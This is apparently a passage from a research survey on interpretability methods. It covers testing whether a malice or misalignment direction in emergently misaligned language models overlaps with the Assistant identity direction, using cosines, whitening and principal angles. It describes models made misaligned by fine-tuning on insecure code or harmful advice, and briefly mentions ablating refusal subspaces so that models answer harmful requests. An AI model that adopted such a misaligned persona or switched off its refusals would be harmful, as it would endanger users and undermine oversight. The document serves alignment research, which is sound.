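Researchers can fix this by balancing the roles on the trait. They can score each role's answers for malice, then remove or down-weight villains until the average role is as malicious as the original Assistant. They should keep the same roles and weights when they extract an axis from the misaligned model. If fine-tuning raises the Assistant's malice to 3 while the average role stays at 0, the new axis is 5n + 3m and its cosine with malice is 0.51. If fine-tuning raises everyone's malice by 3, the cosine stays at zero, as it should, because the change is not specific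 to the Assistant. Researchers should not rebalance the roles after fine-tuning, because matching them to a malicious Assistant would make the cosine zero even if only the Assistant had changed.

Prompts for the trait can cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher compares answers under "you are an evil assistant" with answers under no system prompt. The difference will include both malice and the effect of mentioning an assistant, and the latter may add a positive overlap with the identity direction. If the model plays a villain, the difference will also include a departure from its default character, which adds a negative overlap. The cosine could therefore have either sign.

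Using the default Assistant in both contrasts can make the two directions look negatively related when they aren't. Let E be the mean activation for evil answers, D for the default Assistant and R for the average role. The trait direction is E − D and the identity direction is D − R, so D has opposite signs in the two. If the three means have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, as with E = (1, 0, 0), D = (0, 1, 0) and R = (0, 0, 1), the directions are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Their cosine is −0.5, even though nothing connects evil with the roles. Replacing the default Assistant with a model instructed to be harmless may not help much, because that model probably behaves a lot like the Assistant.

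Researchers can remove this bias by crossing the trait with the identity. They collect answers from a malicious Assistant (A₊), a harmless Assistant (A₋), malicious humans (H₊) and harmless humans (H₋), and compute

r = (A₊ − A₋ + H₊ − H₋)/2

q = (A₊ + A₋ − H₊ − H₋)/2

If the four means are perpendicular and equal in length, as in the previous example, the cosine between r and q is now zero, because the contributions of A₊ and H₋ cancel those of A₋ and H₊. The design works only if the malicious Assistant is still recognisably the Assistant, so a judge should check each answer for identity as well as malice. Lu and colleagues' three labels for role-playing would work for the identity check.

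Using different questions for the two directions, and a third set for testing them, is also worthwhile. Otherwise, odd answers to a few questions could affect both directions and make them look related.

### Reading the same text behind two descriptions

Even with balanced prompts, malicious and harmless answers differ in their words, tone and subject. Nadaf removes these differences by having the model read the same answer twice. The model first writes an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then passes that answer back through the model, once after a description of the speaker as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a description of a careful and helpful writer. Nadaf confirms that the answer's tokens are identical both times, averages the residual stream over those tokens in each pass, and subtracts one average from the other. Because the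 text is the same, the resulting vector reflects what the model has been told about the speaker.

Nadaf used 12 pairs of descriptions for each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), and each pair had its own user prompt. Nadaf built style and topic directions in the same way as controls. An earlier version used a single contrast between formal and casual writing in every field, which made the style directions look more alike across fields. The prompts for a control direction should therefore be as varied as those for the direction it is meant to check.

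Nadaf acknowledges that the method has limits. The descriptions differ in wording and sometimes in length, and the model can still draw on them while it reads the answer. Researchers also need to steer or ablate the direction to find out whether it affects behaviour. The contrast may also weaken when the description and the text conflict, because a model that reads sound, cautious advice from a supposedly reckless writer might partly disregard the description.

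Directions extracted from identical text can still have built-in overlap. Nadaf's directions overlapped the Assistant direction, likely in part because "careful" and "helpful" also describe the Assistant. Researchers could reduce this built-in overlap by combining Nadaf's method with the crossed design. The model would read each answer after each of four descriptions: a reckless AI assistant, a cautious AI assistant, a reckless human and a cautious human. Any remaining overlap between the trait and identity directions could not come from the wording of the answers, and would be less likely to come from the choice of descriptions.

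### Reliability and the noise ceiling

A direction extracted from a limited number of answers is an estimate, and errors in two estimated directions usually make the cosine between them smaller. Small samples can also make a direction seem to separate groups better than it does. When Dadfar first tested the self-reference direction on 10 prompts, the groups were 8.87 standard deviations apart, about twice the gap in a later test on 40 prompts.

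The simplest check is split-half agreement. Researchers divide the answers at random into two halves, extract a direction from each half and compute the cosine c between the two directions. Each direction comes from only half the answers, so they use the Spearman–Brown formula, 2c/(1 + c), to estimate the reliability of the direction extracted from all of them. Drake and Eberstadt used 20 random splits and found a reliability of about 0.98 for each of their misalignment directions, which corresponds to a c of about 0.96.

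Agreement across training runs was much lower. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same model on the same insecure code several times, changing only the random seed, and extracted a misalignment direction from each result. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Collecting more answers from one model would not have revealed this variation. Drake and Eberstadt also resampled the answers from a single model, but they did not report the resulting error bars, which were only a few thousandths wide and would have made the results look far too certain.

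Researchers should also check whether another method gives the same direction. Herbster and colleagues compared the difference of means with logistic regression, which finds the direction that best classifies answers into the two groups. For compassion, the average cosine between the two methods was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest answers were harder to tell apart. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so an identity direction exactly perpendicular to one version of the trait direction could, in the worst case, have a cosine of 0.6 with the other. A modest overlap is therefore not very informative if it appears with only one method.

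Given the reliability of both directions, researchers can calculate how much random error will shrink the cosine between them. If R_t and R_i are the reliabilities of the trait and identity directions, and their errors are independent, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R_t × R_i)

The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is the noise ceiling, the highest cosine one should expect even if the true directions are identical. If the trait direction has a reliability of 0.80 and the identity direction 0.90, the ceiling is √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.51 by this ceiling gives an estimated true cosine of about 0.60.

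If both directions come from one model and the question is about that model, researchers should use split-half reliability, because differences between training runs are real differences between models. If the directions come from separately trained models, agreement across seeds gives a more realistic noise ceiling. Dividing by the noise ceiling corrects only for random error. An Assistant Axis built from a list full of villains could have a split-half reliability of 0.98, and the correction would not remove the malice component that the list introduced.

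## Comparing the two directions by cosine similarity

Once researchers have a malice direction r and an Assistant direction q from the same layer, the simplest way to compare them is to take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(r, q) = (r·q) / (|r||q|)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product r·q by the lengths |r| and |q|, so it doesn't depend on the size of either vector. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for identical ones. If both vectors have length one, it equals r·q.

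Steering by adding αq to an activation raises its projection on r at that layer by α × cos(r, q), whatever the activation was before. The cosine does not measure how later layers transform the change, or whether malice and the Assistant tend to appear in the same answers.

A moderate cosine also suggests more overlap between r and q than there is. The squared cosine is the share of r's squared length that lies along q, so this share is 9% for a cosine of 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) and 25% for a cosine of 0.5 (60 degrees).

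### Chance overlap between directions

Two directions drawn at random in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first of two unit vectors lies along the first coordinate axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.014. Fewer than one random pair in 20 would have a cosine beyond ±0.028.

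The average absolute cosine between random pairs of directions is a very easy standard to beat. Random pairs would average 0.011, while Drake and Eberstadt's misalignment direction and the instruct-minus-base direction average 0.04. That is more than three times as high, but few people would infer coupling from a cosine of 0.04.

Random vectors are a poor comparison because extracted directions all come from differences between answers that a model wrote, and those differences share a few large components. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions for 385 pairs of opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Although the model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, one component accounted for 37% of the variance among the directions and another for 22%. The first roughly tracks intellectual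 competence and the second tracks warmth.

These figures imply a lot of overlap between traits. If the directions have equal lengths and average to about zero, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two of them is at least √(0.37² + 0.22²), or about 0.43, compared with 0.017 for random vectors. A cosine of 0.3 between malice and an identity direction could therefore be ordinary.

Some of this overlap reflects which traits people think go together. Geng and colleagues compared the similarities among the model's trait directions with those in about 77 million human ratings of fictional characters and found a correlation of 0.77. *PERSONA* reports that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine, probably because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive. Malice is a cold trait and the Assistant is a warm character, so we should expect a somewhat negative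 cosine between their directions in almost any model.

A fairer null distribution is the identity direction's cosines with many other trait directions. Lu and colleagues computed these cosines for the Assistant Axis and 240 trait directions. In Qwen 3 32B, traits towards the Assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, while those towards the other end included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. Suppose malice has a cosine of −0.30 with the axis. If 59 of 240 comparison traits have cosines at least as far from zero, malice is in the top 25%, from (59 + 1)/(240 + 1), and its overlap is unremarkable. If only two do, it is in the top 1.2%.

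Researchers should extract the comparison traits in the same way as malice, at the same layer and from a similar number of answers, because noisier directions tend to have smaller cosines. They should also leave out near-synonyms such as cruelty, because any real coupling would affect those traits too and make the cosine for malice look ordinary.

A second comparison, using only other unpleasant traits such as bitterness and pettiness, helps show whether the overlap is specific to malice. If the bitterness direction overlaps with the Assistant direction just as much, the overlap most likely reflects a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant characters.

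### How high-variance directions inflate the cosine

Activations usually vary much more along some directions than along others, a property known as anisotropy. Cosine similarity gives a unit of difference the same weight in every direction. A difference of 10 units along a high-variance direction may be ordinary, but it will affect the cosine far more than a difference of 1 unit along a direction where activations hardly vary. If the malice and Assistant contrasts both happen to have a component along the same high-variance direction, such as one that tracks answer length, their cosine can be large for that reason alone.

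A two-dimensional example shows how far this can go. Let the covariance matrix of the activations be Σ = diag(100, 1), so that they have a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The two directions are

u = (10, 1)

v = (10, −1)

Their dot product is 10 × 10 + 1 × (−1) = 99, and each has length √101. The raw cosine is therefore 99/101, or 0.98.

Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

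u → (10/10, 1/1) = (1, 1)

v → (10/10, −1/1) = (1, −1)

Each contrast is one standard deviation in size along each coordinate. The two have the same sign on the first coordinate and opposite signs on the second, so their dot product is now 1 − 1 = 0 and the whitened cosine is 0. The raw cosine gives the first coordinate 100 times as much weight as the second, whereas the whitened cosine weights them equally.

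In a real model the coordinates are also correlated with one another, so the general formula uses the inverse of the whole covariance matrix:

whitened cosine = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v))

With 5,120 dimensions, Σ has about 13 million distinct entries to estimate. Some directions will have an estimated variance close to zero, and dividing by it would magnify noise. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix so that no variance is too small. Researchers should check that the result hardly changes with the amount of shrinkage.

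This formula is right for differences of means but not for classifier weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two are different kinds of object, although both are lists of d numbers. Dividing a coordinate by 10 shrinks a difference along it tenfold, but a classifier's weight on it must grow tenfold to give the same score. If u and v were classifier weights, whitening would turn them into (100, 1) and (100, −1) and raise their cosine to 0.9998. Extracting both the trait and the identity direction by a difference of means is safest.

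### The causal inner product

The raw cosine is also questionable on theoretical grounds. A language model computes the probabilities of possible next words from the dot products between a vector λ for the preceding text and a vector γ for each word. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, note that replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves these dot products unchanged. The model's predictions stay the same, but the angles between the word vectors can change. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it does not determine the angles.

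Park and colleagues therefore choose angles so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, language and gender can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. An inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles) with this property is called a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that knowing a random vocabulary word's value on one such concept doesn't help predict its value on another. This leads to a family of inner products, from which they use the simplest, uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, which amounts to whitening with the covariance of the word vectors. They acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it to the others.

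"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. With this measure, most unrelated concepts had nearly perpendicular directions, while related ones, such as different verb forms, overlapped. The raw cosine also did fairly well, but it showed a large overlap between the direction for common versus rare words and those for many unrelated concepts. It also missed most of the overlap that the causal inner product found between the English–French direction and the French–German and French–Spanish ones. In Gemma-2B, the raw cosine did not capture meaning at all, but the causal inner product still worked.

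This method is difficult to apply to malice because it uses pairs of single words, and it is hard to think of two words that differ only in the malice of the speaker. It also works at the model's output, and Park and colleagues do not address the intermediate layers from which researchers usually extract trait directions. Researchers can instead whiten with the covariance of the activations at their chosen layer, but the argument for the causal inner product does not necessarily hold there.

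The principle behind the causal inner product is also poorly suited to measuring coupling. Malice and being the Assistant can vary independently, because text can contain malicious and harmless assistants as well as malicious and harmless humans. A causal inner product should therefore make their directions perpendicular even in a model whose own Assistant is malicious, so a cosine of zero would only confirm the undisputed fact that the two concepts are separate.

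Another objection is that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the same transformation to words for emotions. The scores of words for joy along the sadness direction clustered around zero, although one would expect them to be negative because joy and sadness are opposites. They also found nearly perpendicular directions for meaningless categories that grouped words like "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and even for random word vectors from an untrained model. They argue that this happens because whitening pushes the word vectors as close to mutually perpendicular as the number of dimensions allows.

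A whitened cosine needs its own null distribution, which researchers can compute by whitening the comparison traits as well. Suppose the cosines of 240 traits with the Assistant direction have a standard deviation of 0.25 before whitening and 0.02 after. A whitened cosine of 0.06 for malice would then be quite unusual, even though a raw cosine of 0.25 would be ordinary.

### Raw and whitened cosines in misaligned models

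Drake and Eberstadt measured raw and whitened cosines in Qwen2.5-32B. They extracted two misalignment directions, one from a model trained on risky financial advice and one from a model trained on dangerous sports advice. The whitened cosine between the two was 0.04, about the same as for a control direction unrelated to misalignment. The raw cosine was 0.57, which on its own would look like strong evidence for a common misaligned persona. They also compared the base and instruct versions of a single misalignment direction, and the cosine between them fell from about 0.80 to about 0.31 with whitening.

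| Pair of directions | Raw cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice and sports advice | 0.57 (55°) | 0.04 (88°) |
| Base and instruct versions of one persona | 0.80 (37°) | 0.31 (72°) |

Whitening cut the first cosine by a factor of about 14 and the second by a factor of less than 3, so no single factor converts one measure into the other. The largest whitened cosine between directions from different kinds of training data was 0.27, for insecure code and bad medical advice. That cosine ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 when Drake and Eberstadt extracted the code direction from separately trained models. The other five pairs had whitened cosines between 0.03 and 0.12.

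Drake and Eberstadt conclude that anisotropy accounts for much of the raw overlap. The objection from Golechha and colleagues weakens this inference a little, since whitening might have reduced the cosine anyway. But whitening left cosines of 0.27 and 0.31 for other pairs, so it did not erase every relationship. Those two values changed by no more than 0.02 when Drake and Eberstadt varied the shrinkage tenfold.

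All of these compare one trait direction with another. The cosine between a trait direction and an identity direction could be inflated in the same way, because researchers extract both from the same kind of activations.

Steering and activation capping operate on the raw activations, so the raw cosine is the right measure for predicting their immediate effect on the malice score. The whitened cosine is better for testing whether two contrasts are similar after accounting for how much activations normally vary. For coupling, it makes sense to report both measures, each with its own null distribution. If only the raw cosine stands out, researchers should look for a shared high-variance component, such as answer length. If only the whitened cosine stands out, the overlap depends on low-variance directions, which are the hardest to estimate, so researchers should check that the overlap reappears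 in separate halves of the data.

### Centring, layer and sign

Mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation from each vector before comparing them, can greatly change their cosine. If two characters have mean activations of (100, 3) and (100, −3), their cosine is 0.998 because they share a large first coordinate, which may be common to all text. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), which have a cosine of −1.

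A difference of means needs no further centring because anything common to both groups cancels in the subtraction. A character's mean activation still contains that common part, which is a problem if it is used as an identity direction. Lu and colleagues compared the trait directions with both the default Assistant's activation and the Assistant Axis. In Qwen 3 32B, the traits most similar to the activation included pensive, educational and meticulous. This list can partly reflect how each trait overlaps with the average of all activations, so the axis is better for measuring coupling.

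Yao and colleagues explain that directions from different layers are not directly comparable because a given direction may not have the same meaning in both layers, even though their residual streams have the same number of dimensions. The location within a layer matters too. Inside the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, stretching the vectors called queries and applying the inverse change to the vectors called keys leaves the model's output unchanged, so cosines between queries or between keys are partly arbitrary. The residual stream does not have this particular problem.

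Plotting the cosine at every layer alongside that layer's null distribution is useful because a single average can mislead. For example, a cosine of 0.2 in the early layers and −0.2 in the late ones would average to zero. Averaging absolute values, as Drake and Eberstadt did for the instruct-minus-base direction, avoids this cancellation but loses the sign.

Researchers need the sign of the cosine similarity to tell the Assistant's own malice from a rival character's, but the sign is partly a convention. The order of the poles in Geng and colleagues' trait directions is arbitrary, and so is the sign of a principal component. Before comparing the two directions, researchers should confirm that malicious answers score higher than harmless ones on the trait direction, and that the default Assistant scores higher than other characters on the identity direction.

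Drake and Eberstadt's work on fine-tuning shows that the sign of a cosine can be informative, and that a control can change its interpretation. They measured how training on insecure code shifted a model's activations, and took the cosine between this shift and the misalignment direction. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the cosine was 0.17 at the smallest setting and 0.05 at the largest. When they updated all the weights, it was −0.10, a change of sign that absolute values would have hidden.

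However, updating all the weights on secure code also gave a negative cosine. The average over four training runs was −0.065 for secure code and −0.073 for insecure code, so the negative sign was a general effect of this type of training. Under LoRA, the positive sign was specific to insecure code, since secure code gave a cosine of about zero.

### What a high, low or negative cosine supports

A high positive cosine is evidence against the rival-character explanation if it is clearly higher than the cosines for the comparison traits and the identity direction comes from the misaligned model's own Assistant. It does not rule out the possibility that the two directions share a component such as tone. If the trait and the identity were a single variable, the cosine should be close to the noise ceiling, so a value of 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.85 would be evidence against a single variable.

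A cosine near zero rules out little except that the two directions represent a single variable. The identity can still produce the trait without their directions overlapping. A low cosine also doesn't show that the two occur independently. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial data in which some concepts depended on others. When the models had enough dimensions, the directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular whether or not the concepts were dependent.

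We would expect a negative cosine in a well-behaved model, because the directions for unpleasant traits generally point away from the Assistant direction. In a misaligned model, it could mean that a character other than the Assistant is responsible for the misalignment, or it could be left over from before the harmful training.

The change in the cosine is therefore more informative than its value. Suppose the cosine is −0.30 in the original model, −0.28 after benign fine-tuning and −0.05 after harmful fine-tuning. Malice still has a slightly negative cosine with the Assistant direction, but the harmful training has moved the Assistant towards malice much more than the benign training did. Researchers should use the same malice direction, roles and covariance matrix in all three models, so that only the identity direction changes. They should also repeat the comparison over several training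 runs because, as Yao and colleagues argue, a geometric result from one run shouldn't be generalized until other runs reproduce it.

Despite these limits, the cosine is worth computing because it is quick to calculate once the directions exist. Comparing 240 traits with four identity directions at 60 layers takes 57,600 dot products, which a computer can do in seconds. Testing a single pair by steering requires hundreds of answers at several strengths, and a judge to score them. The cosine can therefore help researchers decide which traits and layers to test first. It can also reveal errors in extracting the directions. *PERSONA* reports strongly negative cosines between opposite traits, so if the cosine between "calm" and "nervous" is not strongly negative, something has probably gone wrong.

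Screening for coupling by cosine similarity will produce false alarms. For example, Nadaf removed an overlap of 0.565 with the Assistant direction without changing the outcome. The screen will also miss some real cases, so researchers should test dangerous traits such as malice by intervention even if their cosine is close to zero.

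## Comparing subspaces by principal angles

A cosine compares two lines, but a trait or an identity may occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Suppose malice takes two forms, sadism and scheming, whose directions are perpendicular unit vectors m₁ and m₂. If malicious answers contain equal amounts of both, the difference of means points along m₁ + m₂. An Assistant that is more scheming but less sadistic than other characters might have an identity direction along m₂ − m₁. The cosine between these two directions is zero, since (m₁ + m₂)·(m₂ − m₁) = 1 − 1 = 0, even though the identity direction lies in the plane that m₁ and m₂ span.

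There is good evidence that behaviours and characters both need several dimensions to describe them. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when ablated. They found cones of such directions. Each cone has several perpendicular basis vectors, and any mixture of them in non-negative amounts controls refusal. The characters that Lu and colleagues studied also vary along several dimensions, one of which is the Assistant Axis.

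### Computing the angles and the overlap share

Researchers describe a subspace with k dimensions (its rank) using an orthonormal basis, a set of k perpendicular vectors of length one. They usually find this basis by stacking many difference vectors, such as the differences between activations on paired malicious and harmless answers, and taking the top k singular vectors. These are the k perpendicular directions that account for the largest share of the stack's total squared length.

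Let the columns of a matrix U be the basis of the trait subspace and the columns of V the basis of the identity subspace. The entries of UᵀV are the cosines between each trait vector and each identity vector. These depend on which basis one happens to choose, but the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of UᵀV do not. They are the cosines of the principal angles:

θᵢ = arccos σᵢ

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. A common summary is the overlap share, the mean squared cosine:

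overlap share = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k)/k

The mean squared cosine of the principal angles between two k-dimensional subspaces equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV divided by k, where the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the subspaces. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For random subspaces it averages k/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the activation space. This is k times the average squared cosine between two random directions, which is 1/d.

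For example, take two planes in four dimensions, one containing the first and second axes and the other containing the first and third. Then

UᵀV = [1 0; 0 0]

The singular values are 1 and 0, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the overlap share is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This equals the chance level for two planes in four dimensions, which is 2/4. In a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, the chance level for two planes is about 0.0004, so a share of 0.5 would be far above chance.

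When the ranks differ, researchers divide the sum of squared cosines by the smaller rank. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, a share of 1 then means that the smaller subspace lies wholly inside the larger. Suppose a single identity direction has cosines of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with the four orthonormal basis vectors of a trait subspace. The share is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.39, so 39% of the identity direction's squared length lies in the trait subspace. The only principal angle is arccos √0.39, or about 51 degrees, which is smaller than the identity direction's 60-degree angle with the nearest basis vector. A random direction in a 5,120-dimensional activation space would have an expected share of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008.

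Other summaries give different numbers for the same subspaces. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, and *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) averages the angles. Two planes with both principal angles at 60 degrees have an overlap share of 0.25 but a mean cosine of 0.5.

### Persona subspaces in four domains

Nadaf used the overlap share to test whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct represents a reckless speaker the same way in four domains: medicine, code, finance and sports. For each domain, Nadaf put descriptions of a reckless and a cautious writer before identical text, computed 288 difference vectors across 24 layers, and kept a rank-4 subspace of them. The mean share for the six pairs of domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 0.00078. The shares ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545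 for finance and sports.

| Contrast | Mean share between domains | Typical angle between domains | Overlap with the persona core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (reckless or cautious) | 0.513 | 45° | – |
| Style (such as formal or casual) | 0.801 | 25° | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 50° | 0.097 |
| Chance | 0.00078 | near 90° | 0.0016 |

Style subspaces overlapped even more across domains, with a mean share of 0.801, but that doesn't make style a better explanation of the persona result. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code, so the style subspaces would overlap whether or not recklessness was related to style. The cross-domain share measures how little a contrast changes between domains, not whether two contrasts are the same.

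Nadaf therefore ran a containment test to check whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. For each contrast, Nadaf combined the four domain subspaces into a rank-8 shared core. The persona core had an overlap share of 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, so about 82% of it lies outside style and 90% outside topic. Both overlaps were below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance, but they were far above chance, so recklessness has a stylistic component.

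The individual angles give more information about this component than the average does. A share of 0.182 over eight dimensions means that the squared cosines add up to about 1.46. All eight angles could be about 65 degrees, or one or two dimensions could be largely shared and the rest nearly perpendicular. Nadaf found the second pattern. A researcher could remove those one or two dimensions and check whether the trait still overlaps with the identity.

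The test separates two measured subspaces, but different descriptions of style or recklessness might have put the boundary elsewhere. Nadaf also tested the result by shuffling which domain subspaces counted as persona and which as style. Four domains allow only 70 distinct splits, so the p-value of about 0.015 is the lowest this test can give.

Nadaf's work also reports a mean cosine of 0.565 with the Assistant direction. Squaring this suggests that about a third of the direction's squared length lies in a persona subspace of at most four dimensions. Judging whether that share is unusual would require the same figure for the subspaces of other traits.

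### Separate harmful personas

Drake and Eberstadt seem to have reached a different conclusion. Only one of their six pairs of misalignment directions overlapped substantially after whitening, so they describe the misaligned persona as a partly shared subspace in which each kind of training data has a largely distinct direction.

Their figures are cosines, so we square them before comparing them with Nadaf's shares. The whitened cosine of 0.27 between code and medicine becomes a share of 0.07, whereas Nadaf's share for that pair is 0.479. Whitening accounts for part of the gap. For finance and sports, their raw cosine of 0.57 gives a share of 0.32, which whitening reduces to 0.002. Nadaf's share for that pair is 0.545.

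The extraction methods also differ. Nadaf described the writer to one unmodified model in similar terms for every domain, which should make the subspaces more alike. Drake and Eberstadt took their directions from separately fine-tuned models. A model could have a shared representation of reckless people and still learn a different kind of misbehaviour from each dataset.

Nadaf also found that fine-tuning a model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice moved its activations in nearly the same direction each time, with a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of a similar kind. Random changes are a weak control, however, because they don't teach a model to give advice. A comparison with models fine-tuned on good advice would show how much of the shared movement is specific to harmful data.

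The two studies are compatible if the domains share a component that lies mostly along high-variance directions. Whitening Nadaf's subspaces would test this. To study coupling, it would be best to build the malice subspace from several domains of harmful data and measure how much of the identity direction lies in the part they share and how much lies in the part specific to each domain. An overlap with only the part specific to medical data would be weak evidence of coupling to a trait that recurs across domains.

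### Choosing the rank and the basis

The choice of rank can greatly change the measured overlap. Adding a dimension to the trait subspace never reduces the share of an identity direction that lies inside it, so a researcher who keeps adding dimensions will eventually find a large overlap. With two subspaces of equal rank, changing their rank can raise or lower the share. Nadaf fixed the ranks before the run to guard against choosing them to suit the result.

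A rank of four may have been too high, since by one measure of effective dimension, the persona contrasts in each domain occupied only a little over two dimensions. If two dimensions were identical across domains and the other two were noise, the share would be about 0.5 and the mean angle about 45 degrees. Four moderately similar dimensions, each at 45 degrees, would give the same averages. Researchers should therefore report every angle, along with the share between subspaces extracted from two halves of the same data.

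In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) chose the rank by its effect on behaviour. They extracted subspaces for five categories of request that models refuse, such as deceptive or sexual ones. They then removed one category's subspace from Gemma-2-9B and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed.

| Rank | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories |
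|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

They chose two dimensions because a third did more damage to the other categories without increasing the effect on the intended one. This is a sensible way to choose if researchers do it before looking at the overlap with the identity and use separate prompts.

The top singular vectors are the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) compared subspaces chosen by variance with subspaces chosen by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's output is to small changes. The two kinds of subspace were nearly perpendicular in all seven language models. A high overlap between two variance-based subspaces could therefore involve directions that hardly affect behaviour. *Arithmetic in the Wild* avoids this by searching for subspaces that have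 the expected causal effect before computing the angles between them.

Centring the difference vectors can also change the subspace. Suppose two pairs of malicious and harmless answers have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Without centring, the top direction is (1, 0), the direction the differences share. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the top direction becomes (0, 1). Centring removes the average effect of malice and keeps only the variation around it. Sharma and colleagues centre their differences because they want the structure of that variation, but a centred subspace could miss the ordinary malice direction altogether.

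### Finding a fair baseline

Random subspaces are as weak a baseline as random directions. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) found that eight persona vectors had an effective rank of 1.85 to 3.74, depending on the model. If trait and identity subspaces of rank 4 both lie in the same 20-dimensional space of characters, the mean squared cosine of their principal angles is expected to be 4/20, or 0.2, by chance. That is more than 250 times the chance level for the whole residual stream.

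*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between six-dimensional subspaces from different families of models. Shuffling the words gave an overlap of only 0.025, but a stricter baseline, which kept the size of each word's displacement and randomised its direction, gave 0.636, leaving only about 9% of the original overlap unexplained.

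Sometimes researchers can identify the generic content and remove it. Sharma and colleagues found high overlap between all their categories, mainly because every subspace contained the difference between refusing and complying. After they removed the two components most correlated with that decision, the mean share was 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, and the share varied much more between pairs of categories. Malice and the Assistant could also have this component in common, since malicious characters comply with harmful requests and the Assistant usually refuses them.

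A core will also overlap with the subspaces it was built from. Compressing four unrelated rank-4 subspaces into eight dimensions would still preserve about half of each. That is the baseline for Nadaf's report that the shared persona core captures 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace. Building the core from three domains and testing it on the fourth would be more convincing.

Harmful training may also change the baseline. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave three versions of Qwen3-235B the same 1,000 character descriptions. The characters' activations spanned fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. Everything overlaps more in a smaller space, so if malice and the Assistant overlap more after harmful training, researchers should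 check whether other traits also moved closer to the Assistant. If they did, the model may have become worse at distinguishing characters, and malice may have no special connection to the Assistant.

### What a shared subspace adds to a cosine

Principal angles can reveal an overlap that averaging has hidden, as with the scheming Assistant, and show how many dimensions it involves. Researchers can also use them to separate the shared dimensions from the private ones and test each. Sharma and colleagues did this for pairs of refusal categories. Removing the shared part tended to change refusals in both categories, while removing a private part often had a more specific effect.

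However, squaring the cosines discards their sign, so the overlap share is the same whether malice is associated with the Assistant or with its absence. With a single identity direction q, researchers can recover this information by projecting q onto the trait subspace, which gives p = UUᵀq, and checking which malicious answers score highly along p. In the opening example, scheming answers would score positively and sadistic ones negatively, so only scheming would be associated with the Assistant.

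The overlap share is also symmetric, but causal influence may not be. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests greatly changed how the model responded to harmful and sexual ones, but the reverse had little effect. Across pairs of categories and layers, the correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. A trait subspace that lies entirely inside the identity subspace could still have no effect on what the Assistant does. Influence is also possible without overlap, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one refusal direction can affect another that is perpendicular to it.

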